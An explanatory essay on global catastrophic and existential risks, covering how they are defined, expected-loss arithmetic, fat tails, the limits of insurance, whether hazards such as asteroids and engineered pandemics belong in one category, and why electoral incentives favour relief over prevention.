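# Global catastrophic risks: what sets them apart and why governments neglect them

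## What separates a global catastrophic risk from an ordinary one

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm human civilisation worldwide. The standard examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war and a large asteroid impact. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in wider definitions, the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The academic study of these risks is recent. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, trace it to the nuclear physicists of the early twentieth century who grew alarmed at the uses of their own work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a single field of study in 2002, and research centres opened at Oxford and Cambridge over the following decade. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management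 Act.

Much of the writing on global catastrophic risks complains that governments neglect them, though some scholars disagree. Either position needs to explain how these risks differ from the floods, fires and road crashes that governments deal with every week. If they don't differ, the institutions that handle ordinary risks ought to be able to handle these too.

The usual list of hazards is fairly short. Congress gave as examples nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt and drastic climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the study that the Act required, took the last item to mean artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms. Academic lists are longer. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a book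 that shaped much of the later work, adds worldwide tyranny, economic collapse and scientific experiments that go out of control. Whether such different hazards belong in one category is disputed.

### Definitions in law and in scholarship

The U.S. Code (2022) defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no minimum death toll or financial loss. ProPublica's summary of the legislation, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), gives the wording of the June 2022 version as "harm, set back, or destroy". Dropping "destroy" probably changes little, since anything that destroys civilisation also harms it.

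Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that the term has no sharp definition, and use it for a risk that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They consider a disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, too small to qualify. One that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion is large enough, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the threshold between these figures vague.

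These definitions do not cover all the same events, because the academic threshold is based on how many people suffer and the legal test on what happens to civilisation. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the Taiping Rebellion of 1851–1864 and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, each of which killed more than 10 million people, almost all of them in one country. Neither seems to have set back human civilisation *at the global scale*, so neither would count on a plain reading of the Act.

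The definitions differ more on existential risk. Congress limited the term to human extinction. Bostrom and Cirkovic also include anything that would permanently and drastically reduce the quality of life of intelligent beings that originate on Earth. Under their definition, a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow is an existential catastrophe. Under the Act, it might be a global catastrophe, but it isn't an existential one as long as people survive.

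Other scholars have tried to replace the 10 million figure with a share of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani adopt a threshold of 10%, which the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish research funder, proposed in 2016, and they note that another group prefers 25%. They call the 10 million and 10% figures arbitrary. The choice of threshold greatly affects which events qualify. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at most about 100 million people, or 5.4% of humanity, which makes it a global catastrophe by the 2008 standard but leaves it well short of the newer one. Covid-19 has 7 million recorded deaths, below the old threshold, and upper estimates of around 20 million, which are above it but far below 10% of the population. A 25% threshold would now mean 2 billion deaths. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes with approval a passage on climate change in which Willis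 and colleagues call that "a very high bar". They found no published study that suggested a single mass-mortality event from climate change on such a scale.

A threshold based only on deaths also includes too much. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, as Willis and colleagues point out, yet nobody lists either as a global catastrophic risk. They explain that the threshold is tacitly meant for new events with a sudden onset, whereas heart disease is a permanent condition that civilisation has so far managed to live with. They themselves also count slow-moving harms, such as the gradual failure of institutions. Besides deaths, they consider an event's effects on ecosystems, economies, governments, and people's health and control over their own lives.

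None of these definitions requires a risk to be improbable. The Act covers threats that, "with varying likelihood", may have severe consequences, and Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes global catastrophic risks as those of the highest magnitude "regardless of their probability". Calling a hazard improbable requires evidence about that particular hazard, though people often describe the whole group as "low-probability, high-impact" events.

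### The same expected loss, two different dangers

The usual way to compare a rare disaster with a common one is by expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. For example, a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 200 deaths both have an expected loss of 100 deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the first deserves no less attention than the second, as reported in *Worst-Case Scenarios, by Cass R. Sunstein*, City Journal's review of his book.

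Now take an event with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 80 million people, which is about 1% of everyone alive. Its expected loss is 0.001 × 80,000,000, or 80,000 deaths a year. To find the chance that it happens at least once in a century, work out the chance that it fails to happen a hundred times in a row and subtract that from one:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%.

This assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that one year's outcome has no effect on the next. On those assumptions, the small yearly chance adds up to about 7.7% over the lifetime of a child born today who lives to 80.

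A road network on which crashes kill 80,000 people every year has the same expected loss. But crashes are mostly separate events, so their number averages out. If they were fully independent, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by only about 280 deaths (the square root of 80,000). Real road tolls vary more than that, with the weather and the economy, but people can still predict roughly how many will die next year. Police record the crashes, so engineers can find a dangerous junction, rebuild it and check whether the deaths stop. A new safety rule that cuts the toll by 5% saves 4,000 lives a year, and the drop shows up in the figures almost at once.

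A catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 80 million people causes 80,000 deaths a year in expectation. That average never appears in a table of deaths, because in any given year the catastrophe kills either nobody or 80 million. If a government halved the risk to 0.05%, it would save 40,000 lives a year in expectation, ten times as many as the road rule. Yet the chance of a century without the catastrophe would rise only from 90.5% to 95.1%, and a person who lived through such a century could not tell from experience whether the government had reduced the risk.

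Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, draw the same line with smoking, which they estimate kills 400,000 Americans a year. They do not call this a catastrophe, because it is the sum of many isolated risks, but they would call a single natural disaster that killed 400,000 people a monumental catastrophe. The deaths matter equally in both cases, and on expected loss alone the two dangers deserve the same effort. The case for treating catastrophes separately therefore has to rest on things that expected loss leaves out.

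### What expected loss leaves out

The first difference is the size of the worst case. Disaster death tolls vary far more than human heights, which cluster around an average, with no adult ten times as tall as another. Viscusi and Zeckhauser found that the death tolls of earthquakes, floods, tornadoes and hurricanes follow a power law, p(x) = cxᵈ, where p(x) is how often a disaster with x deaths occurs, c is a constant and d is a negative constant. Each tenfold rise in deaths therefore makes a disaster rarer by the same factor. If that factor is small enough, the distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme events are rare but common enough to dominate the total harm. Suppose disasters ten times as deadly are only five times as rare. A century with 100 disasters that each kill 10 people will then have 20 that kill 100, four that kill 1,000 and, on average, 0.8 that kill 10,000. The expected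 deaths at each size are 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000, so most of them come from a disaster of the largest size, which may not occur in that century at all.

The worst disaster so far is therefore a poor guide to the worst one possible. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 released an estimated 257,000 barrels. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010 released nearly twenty times as much, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser remark that the earlier spill gave little hint of it. These are all local or regional disasters, though. Extending the curve from hurricanes to events that kill tens of millions is extrapolation, because there are far too few global catastrophes to plot, and the curve must in any case stop at the number of people alive. The fat tail is a reason to take the extreme cases seriously, but it cannot be used to work out how often they occur.

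People normally insure against large, rare losses, but insurance works only if the losses are largely independent. An insurer that covers 10,000 scattered houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down in a year, expects about 100 fires and will hardly ever see more than 130. The owners of the roughly 9,900 houses that don't burn pay for the rest through their premiums. If all 10,000 houses would instead burn in a single firestorm, again with a 1% yearly chance, the expected number of claims is still 100. But the actual number is either zero or 10,000, and the premiums cannot cover 10,000 claims. Viscusi and Zeckhauser give the example of the American mortgage crisis, in which banks thought they were diversified because they held enormous numbers of home loans, but all the loans depended on the same house prices.

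A regional disaster still leaves somebody outside it who can pay. Insurers draw on premiums from other countries, and a government taxes the dry provinces to rebuild the flooded one. A global catastrophe shrinks or removes that outside. Bostrom and Cirkovic's book has a chapter on the insurance industry by Peter Taylor, who concludes that private insurers can cover these risks only to a very limited extent. Money is also the wrong remedy for much of the harm. Viscusi and Zeckhauser observe that no payment compensates a person for being killed, and that for losses of this sort the effort should go into preventing them. So prevention, meaning spending before a disaster to make it less likely or less harmful, has to do work that insurance and relief do elsewhere. (Relief is spending afterwards, to help victims and rebuild.)

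Some of the losses would also be irreversible. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) notes that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way, and he separates two more useful meanings. The first is the loss of flexibility, which makes a step that closes off later choices worse than one that leaves them open. The second is the loss of something unique that nothing can replace. In an earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) drew a practical rule from the first meaning. When regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay for an "option", a measure that keeps it possible to prevent the harm later.

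Extinction is irreversible in both senses, but most global catastrophes would not be. Humanity recovered from the 1918 influenza and from two world wars. Willis and colleagues have medium confidence in what is known about recovery from catastrophes of that size, but low confidence in what is known about recovery from a collapse of civilisation. How much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors is an ethical question, because it depends on how much weight one gives to people who do not yet exist. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, count perhaps 80 trillion possible future people and conclude that even a tiny chance of losing them should dominate policy. The political scientist Joseph Nye called the result a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Even someone who rejects the utilitarian argument can think that preventing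 the deaths of eight billion living people justifies considerable effort.

There is also little evidence about how often global catastrophes happen. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, an observer needs about 3,000 years without one to rule out that figure with 95% confidence. Few written records go back that far, and the record for modern technology is much shorter. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which by the same arithmetic is compatible with any yearly risk from almost zero up to about 3.6%. That range assumes the risk has stayed constant during the Cold War and since, which it surely has not.

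For extinction, the historical record is biased as well as short. Bostrom and Cirkovic warn against inferring that species-ending disasters must be very rare because none has ever happened to humans. Any species able to look back over its history has necessarily not gone extinct, so people would find no extinction in their past whether such disasters were common or rare. The record therefore does little to settle how common they are. This problem, which Bostrom and Cirkovic call an observation selection effect, is weaker for disasters that leave plenty of survivors to record them.

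Societies mostly make themselves safer by learning from their errors, as the road engineers do. Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that this method cannot work for existential risks, since there would be no later occasion to apply the lesson. Societies could learn from a lesser global catastrophe, but only after tens of millions of people had died. Sundaram and Mani describe smaller disasters as the only guide available. Studying them is sensible, but the fat tail limits how much they reveal about larger ones. A city that has learned to handle past floods may know very little about one twenty times as large. Success is also hard to learn from. Viscusi and Zeckhauser imagine that American security measures cut the chance of another attack like that of 11 September 2001 from 10% to 5% over the following decade. That would have been a major achievement, but nobody would have been able to tell that the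 risk had fallen.

The last difference is that reducing a global catastrophic risk is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country whether or not that country helped to pay. A state that deflects an asteroid protects all the others and cannot exclude those that contributed nothing. Suppose a country with 4% of the world's people pays to halve the risk in the worked example. This saves 40,000 expected lives a year, but if deaths would fall evenly across the world, only 1,600 of those saved would be its own citizens. A government that counts only those 1,600 may reject a measure that is well worth its cost to the world as a whole. Each government also has a reason to wait for another to pay, which economists call free riding. Sundaram and Mani cite the further argument that the people who gain most are future generations, who cannot contribute to the cost.

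This description best fits measures that stop a catastrophe from happening anywhere. It does not fit every form of protection. Bomb shelters and national food stores mainly protect the country that owns them, and road safety largely benefits the people who pay for the roads.

### Low probability and unknown probability

The 0.1% in the worked example could have come from statistics or from judgment. Bostrom and Cirkovic describe the first case. If good statistics over a long period show an impact about once in a thousand years, with no trend, a scientist without more specific information has sound reason to put the chance for next year at about 0.1%. In the second case, a thoughtful person considered a danger with no history, and 0.1% felt about right. The later arithmetic is the same in both cases, but one good argument could change the second estimate tenfold within a month.

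Some of these hazards do have a low probability. Willis and colleagues report that an asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough to devastate the whole planet, hits Earth roughly once in ten million years. Even if it killed all eight billion people, the expected loss would be 800 deaths a year, a hundredth of the figure in the worked example. This ignores future generations, as expected losses usually do. Willis and colleagues also put the chance of a volcanic supereruption at about one in 15,000 a year, but that estimate is less certain because the geological record has gaps.

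There is no comparable number for nuclear war. Willis and colleagues found estimates for this century that ranged from negligible to more than 80%, and they stress that the risk can change quickly because it depends on what leaders decide. They decline to rank their six hazards by probability because the evidence behind the figures differs too much from one hazard to the next. They also warn against the common mistake of taking low confidence in an estimate to mean that the event is improbable. Low confidence means that the estimate could easily change, and it could go up.

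AI is the clearest example of a risk whose likelihood is hard to estimate. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little data or rigorous modelling to base an estimate on. Some experts nevertheless think the chance is far from remote. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at about 1 in 10 over the next century, higher than for any other hazard he considered. Sundaram and Mani report that critics consider his figures subjective and think they take too little account of the evidence. Ord himself considers the figures highly uncertain.

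Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI comes to about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over a hundred years. That is the same annual probability as in the worked example, but the harm would fall on all of humanity and its descendants. If the estimate is right, many people now alive could well face an AI catastrophe. A lack of data doesn't justify a lower estimate, so anyone who rejects Ord's still needs an argument for one. The way people treat very unlikely events is therefore a good explanation for the neglect of asteroids, but it explains the neglect of AI only if policymakers believe an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

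## Whether such different dangers belong in one category

An asteroid and an engineered virus have almost nothing in common physically, and they call for different specialists and tools, such as astronomers for the first and vaccines for the second. They belong in one category only if governments neglect them for the same reasons or can guard against them with some of the same measures. Several groups of scholars object to the category as it stands, for different and partly conflicting reasons.

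### What the dangers share

The main similarity between these dangers is political. Viscusi and Zeckhauser mostly stress how much catastrophes differ, but they observe that any given disaster is unlikely to happen during a particular politician's time in office. The natural response is to do little about it, even when action would be well worth its cost. This applies to asteroids as much as to laboratory leaks, so a remedy for this neglect, such as a protected budget, could cover both.

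Some remedies also overlap. Sundaram and Mani describe a scheme by Shahar Avin and colleagues that sorts catastrophes by which vital system fails, how the harm spreads, and why prevention failed. After a large asteroid impact, the failing system would be food production, because dust would block the sunlight crops need. A nuclear war or a volcanic supereruption could also darken the sky, so food reserves would help after all three. Suppose a reserve costs $10 billion a year and avoids an expected $4 billion of harm from each hazard. Separate offices for asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war would each reject it as too expensive, but a single office covering all three would count $12 billion of benefits and build it.

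Continuity of government means arranging in advance who takes command if a country's leaders are dead or out of reach, and the arrangements are much the same whatever the catastrophe. Warning systems overlap less, because the telescopes that detect asteroids can't detect a virus, but governments can alert the public to both through the same channels.

A common category also makes it easier to compare hazards and to notice when a government spends heavily on one and almost nothing on another. But such comparisons can go wrong. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption this century at 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani report that Mani and a colleague, Michael Cassidy, put the chance of an eruption that threatens civilisation as high as 1 in 6, and that they fear low figures like Ord's steer money away from volcanoes. The two estimates measure different things, since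 an eruption can threaten civilisation without ending humanity's prospects. Anyone who uses such estimates to set budgets needs to check that they refer to the same kind of event.

The last argument for one category is that it could clarify who is responsible. Sundaram and Mani find that hazards are usually governed separately, and that an institution may not realise that a danger in its field could become catastrophic. Weaknesses that matter for several hazards, such as fragile food supplies, tend to be no institution's responsibility. If a legislature made one office answer for the extreme cases, legislators would at least know whom to question.

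### Different causes, different remedies

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that catastrophes with "disparate anatomies" need different treatment, and they sort catastrophes by who causes the harm and who suffers it. Nature causes earthquakes, although people usually make the damage worse by where and how they build. In an oil spill, one firm harms outsiders, while in climate change many people harm a climate they all share.

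These structures rule out some tools and favour others. Nobody can be sued for causing a natural earthquake, so governments have to rely on building codes, public information and insurance. Courts can make an oil company pay for the damage it causes. Climate change requires an agreement among the emitters. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think such an agreement is achievable among equals but very hard among parties in positions as different as those of China and the United States.

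One proposal for deepwater drilling shows how specific a remedy can be. It would make the lead firm liable for all damage and require it to prove that it could pay for a very bad accident, perhaps $20 billion, the size of the fund BP set up after its 2010 spill. The government would then tax the firm on the expected damage beyond that sum. Under the same rule, a laboratory with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that did $10 trillion of harm would pay about $100 million a year in tax.

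The probability, 1 in 100,000 in this example, is hard to estimate. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest that insurers or rival firms could bid to cover a share of the excess damage, say 5%, and that the government could calculate the tax from the lowest bid. This might work for an oil spill, but for the virus, a 5% share would be about $500 billion. Hardly any insurer could pay that, and a bidder that expects to go bankrupt if the disaster happens has little reason to price the risk honestly. Most of their examples are spills, storms and financial crises, and the liability scheme is mostly unsuited to global catastrophes, though their point about causes still applies.

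This is partly because the largest catastrophes could disable the legal system itself. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's literature, cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's argument that criminal charges are little use against someone who has already destroyed the penal system. Man-made global catastrophes share this feature and oil spills do not, which is a point in favour of the category.

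Viscusi and Zeckhauser also reject a single administrator for catastrophes. They grant that unity has advantages, but say most of the agencies involved have other work that should stay separate. A defender of the category can accept this, since a health ministry deals with both cancer and broken legs without being expected to treat them the same way.

### Cascades and slow collapse

Researchers who study systemic risk, the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads to the rest, think the usual list separates the dangers too much. Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues, in *global systemic risk*, point out that scholars typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, although these dangers can interact and small local shocks can spread.

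Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, accept that some events could destroy humanity on their own. But civilisation could also collapse slowly, they argue, through a run of undramatic failures that no list of hazards would include. They write risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside event, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is whatever makes a society likely to suffer serious harm, such as weak buildings. Exposure is the contact between the two, such as a city's position in an earthquake zone. Suppose each year has a 1% chance of an eruption large enough to darken the sky, and such an eruption would have a 10% chance of causing a global famine with present food stocks. The yearly risk of famine is then 0.1%. Nobody can stop a volcano, but larger stocks that cut the 10% to 5% would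 halve the risk, as would halving the number of eruptions.

The world is vulnerable in many different ways. It depends on a few staple crops, and the same flawed computer chips run in machines everywhere. Some governments keep weaknesses on purpose, as when an intelligence service finds a security hole in vital software and leaves it open for its own use. With enough weaknesses like these, a fairly small shock could start a large collapse. Sundaram and Mani describe research on volcanic eruptions that are too moderate to appear on a list of supereruptions but happen near places where shipping lanes and submarine cables run close together.

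Liu and colleagues also worry that governments will adopt a simple technical fix for one hazard and conclude that they are safe, when their safety is only "symbolic". The warning is reasonable, but Liu and colleagues do not estimate how likely a slow global collapse is. Their historical evidence comes from the fall of regional civilisations, whose neighbours often survived. It is an open question whether a worldwide economy is more fragile than those societies because everything is connected, or less fragile because help can come from further away.

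The field has partly accepted the criticism. Jehn and colleagues find that early work assessed each hazard separately, while later work pays more attention to vulnerability and to links between hazards. They sorted the literature into ten clusters by shared references and found at least some overlap between all ten, though it was sometimes very small. They had searched only for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk, which makes some overlap likely. Liu and colleagues admit that the wider view adds complexity and so makes it harder to frame a response. An office responsible for every weakness in modern society would struggle to decide which to address first.

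### Contested values and a small field

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), written by two members of the field at its research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, mainly criticises Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Bostrom holds that humanity ought to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and he counts a permanent failure to reach it as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would be in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this.

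Ord offers a more neutral definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He leaves the question of what that potential is to the Long Reflection, his name for a patient discussion to be held once humanity has made itself safe. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can protect a potential without first deciding what it includes. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but someone who cares more about virtue or equality than about technology might disagree.

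This is a strong reply to Ord, but it weakens the idea of a global catastrophic risk much less. People can see the deaths of hundreds of millions as a catastrophe without a theory of humanity's potential. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that extinction is bad, and they want research on hazards to continue. They propose that scholars study the causes of catastrophe and extinction separately from the question of which futures are best. Congress's extinction-only definition of existential risk comes close to this.

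Cremer and Kemp also object that a small and unrepresentative group shaped the field, and the figures largely support them. A review by Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications, and that about 75% of authors are men, judging by their first names. It lists works by Bostrom, Ord, and Bostrom with Cirkovic as the most prominent. Kemp is one of the review's authors, but its data are public, so anyone can check them. Part of the imbalance is not peculiar to this field, because science in general has more male than female authors. The imbalance also doesn't prove the definitions wrong, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. They worry that relying on one uncommon outlook is risky when so much about morality and the future is uncertain.

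### An asteroid and an engineered pandemic

How much these objections matter depends on what one wants to do about a given danger. An engineered pandemic, unlike an asteroid impact, results from human action, whether accidental or deliberate, so governments can inspect laboratories, punish negligence or ban the most dangerous experiments. Human involvement also makes the danger harder to control, because an attacker can study the defences and look for a way round them.

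One capable space agency could deflect an asteroid for everyone. When Viscusi and Zeckhauser wrote in 2012, no available technology could do this, but ten years later NASA's DART mission changed the path of a small asteroid. Preventing an engineered pandemic, by contrast, requires every country with advanced laboratories to control them, because a single lapse may be enough to start one, however much other countries spend on safety.

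Astronomers can often see an asteroid coming years or decades ahead, and each new observation makes its path clearer. A long warning can even be a drawback. Viscusi and Zeckhauser expect that nations would work together wholeheartedly against an asteroid due to hit in five years, but that with fifty years to go they would waste time arguing over who should pay. The first sign of an engineered virus may be a cluster of sick people, and by then the virus is already spreading.

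Liu and colleagues list the lack of an asteroid defence, alternative foods and refuges among humanity's vulnerabilities. The table compares these and other measures for both dangers.

| Measure | Asteroid impact | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Telescopes and deflection missions | Can prevent the impact | No use |
| Laboratory controls | No use | Can prevent the release |
| Vaccines and disease surveillance | Useful only against outbreaks afterwards | Limit the spread |
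| Food reserves | Feed people while dust blocks the sun | Feed people if illness disrupts farms and deliveries |
| Foods that need no sunlight | Replace failed crops | Little use, since crops still grow |
| Refuges | Need food for a long time | Need isolation from infected people |
| Continuity of government | Useful | Useful |

Different catastrophes share no prevention measures, but the measures that help people survive them overlap a good deal. The details still differ and can even conflict. After an asteroid impact, countries with spare food would need to ship it to the rest of the world, but in a pandemic the ships' crews might carry the infection with them.

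### Where the category is useful

A treasury has good reason to consider these dangers together. It has to choose between projects such as an asteroid telescope and a vaccine factory, and food reserves may be worth their cost only if it counts their benefits across several hazards. Sundaram and Mani note that preparing for extreme cases also makes societies better able to cope with smaller, more frequent shocks, so some of the money does good even if no global catastrophe comes.

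The category is also useful for oversight. One office could ask the space agency and the health ministry the same questions: how bad the worst case is, who would act, and what each has done so far. The office would not have to run either one, so Viscusi and Zeckhauser's objection to a single administrator would not apply.

Another reason to keep such an office weak is that governments might use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, as Cremer and Kemp fear. They point out that the danger of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a launch. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for each disaster's size and severity. The study covered disasters of ordinary size and does not prove that the powers caused the extra deaths, but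 it is still a reason to give the office a duty to report and no authority to command.

Grouping these dangers together does little to help the technical work of preventing each one at its source. The people who track asteroids and the people who secure laboratories need different data, training and laws, and a joint programme would mostly add administrative work. But someone outside these teams still has to check whether a measure against one danger would increase another. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which might catch a person engineering a deadly virus. The same technology could help a dictatorship find and crush its opponents, or reveal the location of hidden nuclear weapons and so weaken deterrence. A team that worked only on pandemics would have little reason to consider either possibility.

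## The view that elections reward relief and not prevention

Many political scientists trace the neglect of disasters to elections. Voters often judge a leader by what happened or what the leader did during the last term. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) calls this habit, known as retrospective voting, a foundational concept in research on democratic accountability. It favours relief over prevention, because people who get a cheque after a flood know that they got it, but when prevention works there is no flood to make them notice it. Leaders who want to stay in office therefore have a reason to spend too little on prevention.

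Even leaders who aren't cynical can neglect prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, grant that politicians may have higher aims, but winning the next election comes first. A leader who funds precautions that nobody notices may lose to a rival who doesn't, and the rival then sets the budget.

Most Americans surveyed for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) want more prevention. However, the paper also cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Leaders who make this mistake will underspend on prevention even if voters would have rewarded them for spending more.

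### A four-year term and a thousand-year event

Take again the event with a 0.1% chance each year of killing 80 million people. The chance that a leader who serves for four years never faces it is

0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996, or about 99.6%.

For a leader who serves two terms, the figure is still 99.2%. But the cost of prevention is certain and immediate, in the form of higher taxes or popular projects that go unfunded. The benefit almost always comes during someone else's term, and nobody sees that benefit if the measure prevents the catastrophe altogether.

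The judge Richard Posner also blamed short terms of office in The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* (2006). Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, gives the example of New Orleans, where army engineers had put the chance of a great flood at 0.33% a year. That adds up to almost 10% over thirty years, but only about 1.3% over a four-year term. A politician could reasonably take that risk, but it was much larger for a family with a thirty-year mortgage. The city flooded in 2005. For a rarer, global disaster, the ratio between the two risks would be similar, but both would be smaller and easier to ignore.

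The electoral incentive to neglect prevention applies only to hazards that leaders believe are improbable. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does not rule out a yearly risk as high as 3.6%, and at that rate a leader would have a 14% chance of facing a nuclear war within four years. A leader who believed that figure would have a selfish reason to act.

### Two tests for the same programme

Prevention that is worthwhile for society may not be worthwhile for the person in charge. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. The catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm to the country that pays for the programme. Suppose the leader would lose 0.2 percentage points of the vote by funding the programme, because the money could have gone to something voters notice, and would lose 20 points if a catastrophe happened during the term.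 Over a four-year term, the programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe from about 0.4% to about 0.2%.

| | Society | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention pays if | probability × harm avoided > cost | votes earned > votes lost, before the next election |
| Gain | 0.05% × $10 trillion = $5 billion a year | 0.2% × 20 points = 0.04 points |
| Loss | $1 billion a year | 0.2 points |
| Result | Worth doing | Not worth doing |

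The programme's benefit to society is five times its cost, yet it loses the leader five times as many votes as it gains. This would hardly change if voters punished leaders more harshly. Even if the catastrophe took 50 points from the leader, enough to eliminate a typical winner's support, the programme would gain the leader only 0.1 points.

The result is different for a common hazard. A flood with a 20% yearly chance has a 59% chance of happening at least once in four years, and halving the yearly chance reduces that to 34%. If a flood loses the leader just 2 points, the flood programme saves about 0.5 points on average, which is more than the 0.2 it loses. So if the electoral theory is right, we would expect governments to neglect the rarest hazards most. Keefer, Neumayer and Plümper (2011), in *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention*, found that earthquake mortality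 is lower in countries that are more prone to earthquakes, which roughly fits this prediction. But a government that cared only about saving lives would also enforce its building codes more strictly where earthquakes are common, so the pattern doesn't show that votes are the reason.

Relief wins votes much more easily than prevention because the money reaches identifiable people soon after a disaster, often before an election. This fits Healy and Malhotra's data on American presidential elections, in which voters rewarded relief spending but not prevention spending. Politicians also seem to be aware of this. Healy and Malhotra cite a study by Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel that attributed nearly half of the US emergency agency's relief payments to political considerations rather than need.

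### Why voters might not reward prevention

Healy and Malhotra list five possible reasons why voters reward relief and not prevention. In a later article for Good Authority, a political science website, Malhotra applied their argument to the lack of preparation for Covid-19 and conceded that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way. The reasons are still worth separating because some apply much more strongly to global catastrophes than to floods.

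Relief mostly consists of payments to individuals, while prevention mostly consists of public goods such as flood defences. Suppose a government with 100 million taxpayers spends $1 billion, or $10 from each. It could give $10,000 in relief to each of 100,000 flooded households, who would notice the money. Spent on prevention, the same amount would make everyone slightly safer, but no household could identify its share of the benefit. Most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe also goes to foreigners, who have no vote.

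Prevention is also hard to see. Many voters know little about policy, and journalists are more likely to report a dramatic rescue than the training that made it possible. News coverage affects which issues people have in mind when they judge a leader, so voters give relief more weight. This problem applies to both floods and pandemics, and publicity could fix it more easily than the others.

Politicians who work on prevention may also leave office before it earns them any credit. A flood wall may prove its worth ten years after the mayor who built it has retired, and the mayor then in office gets the credit. No politician can expect credit for preparing for an event with a 0.1% yearly chance, because about 690 years must pass before it is more likely than not to have happened.

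Voters can see how much a relief cheque is worth, but even a voter who knows about a flood wall and remembers who built it may not know what it achieved. To find out, the voter would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the wall, which nobody can observe. High water against the wall at least suggests that it prevented a flood. If a laboratory rule stops a researcher from creating a dangerous virus, there may be no visible evidence at all.

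Finally, voters may be shortsighted, giving little weight to benefits that arrive late. To someone who discounts the future by 10% a year, avoiding $10 of damage in thirty years is worth only 57 cents today, so spending $1 on it looks like a waste. At 3% a year, it is worth $4.12. Shortsightedness differs from the problem of credit, where voters may care a great deal about the later benefit but thank the wrong politician for it.

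Gilens and colleagues object that most of these reasons explain why people might not want prevention, rather than why they don't vote for it. The only exception they see is lack of information. That seems too strict, because a voter who badly wants prevention can still credit the wrong leader or fail to see that a measure worked. But they are right that the remedies differ, since better information would not change the votes of people who would rather have a relief cheque.

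### Voters who suspect the spender

All five reasons involve some limit on what voters notice or care about. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which fully rational voters still fail to reward prevention because they are unsure of politicians' motives.

In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) assumes that voters can see what a politician spends on prevention, whether a disaster happens, and what relief follows. They do not know how likely the disaster was or which politicians are corrupt. Corrupt politicians profit from prevention spending, so they will spend on it even when voters gain nothing. Voters can therefore take such spending as a sign that a politician may be corrupt.

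In a made-up example, 20 out of 100 politicians are corrupt and would build a sea wall whatever the danger, because a friend owns the construction company. The other 80 are honest and build only if they learn that the danger is serious, which 8 of them do. A voter who sees a wall going up knows that the politician responsible is one of 28, of whom 20 are corrupt. The chance that this politician is corrupt is therefore 71%, compared with 20% for one picked at random, so the voter votes the politician out.

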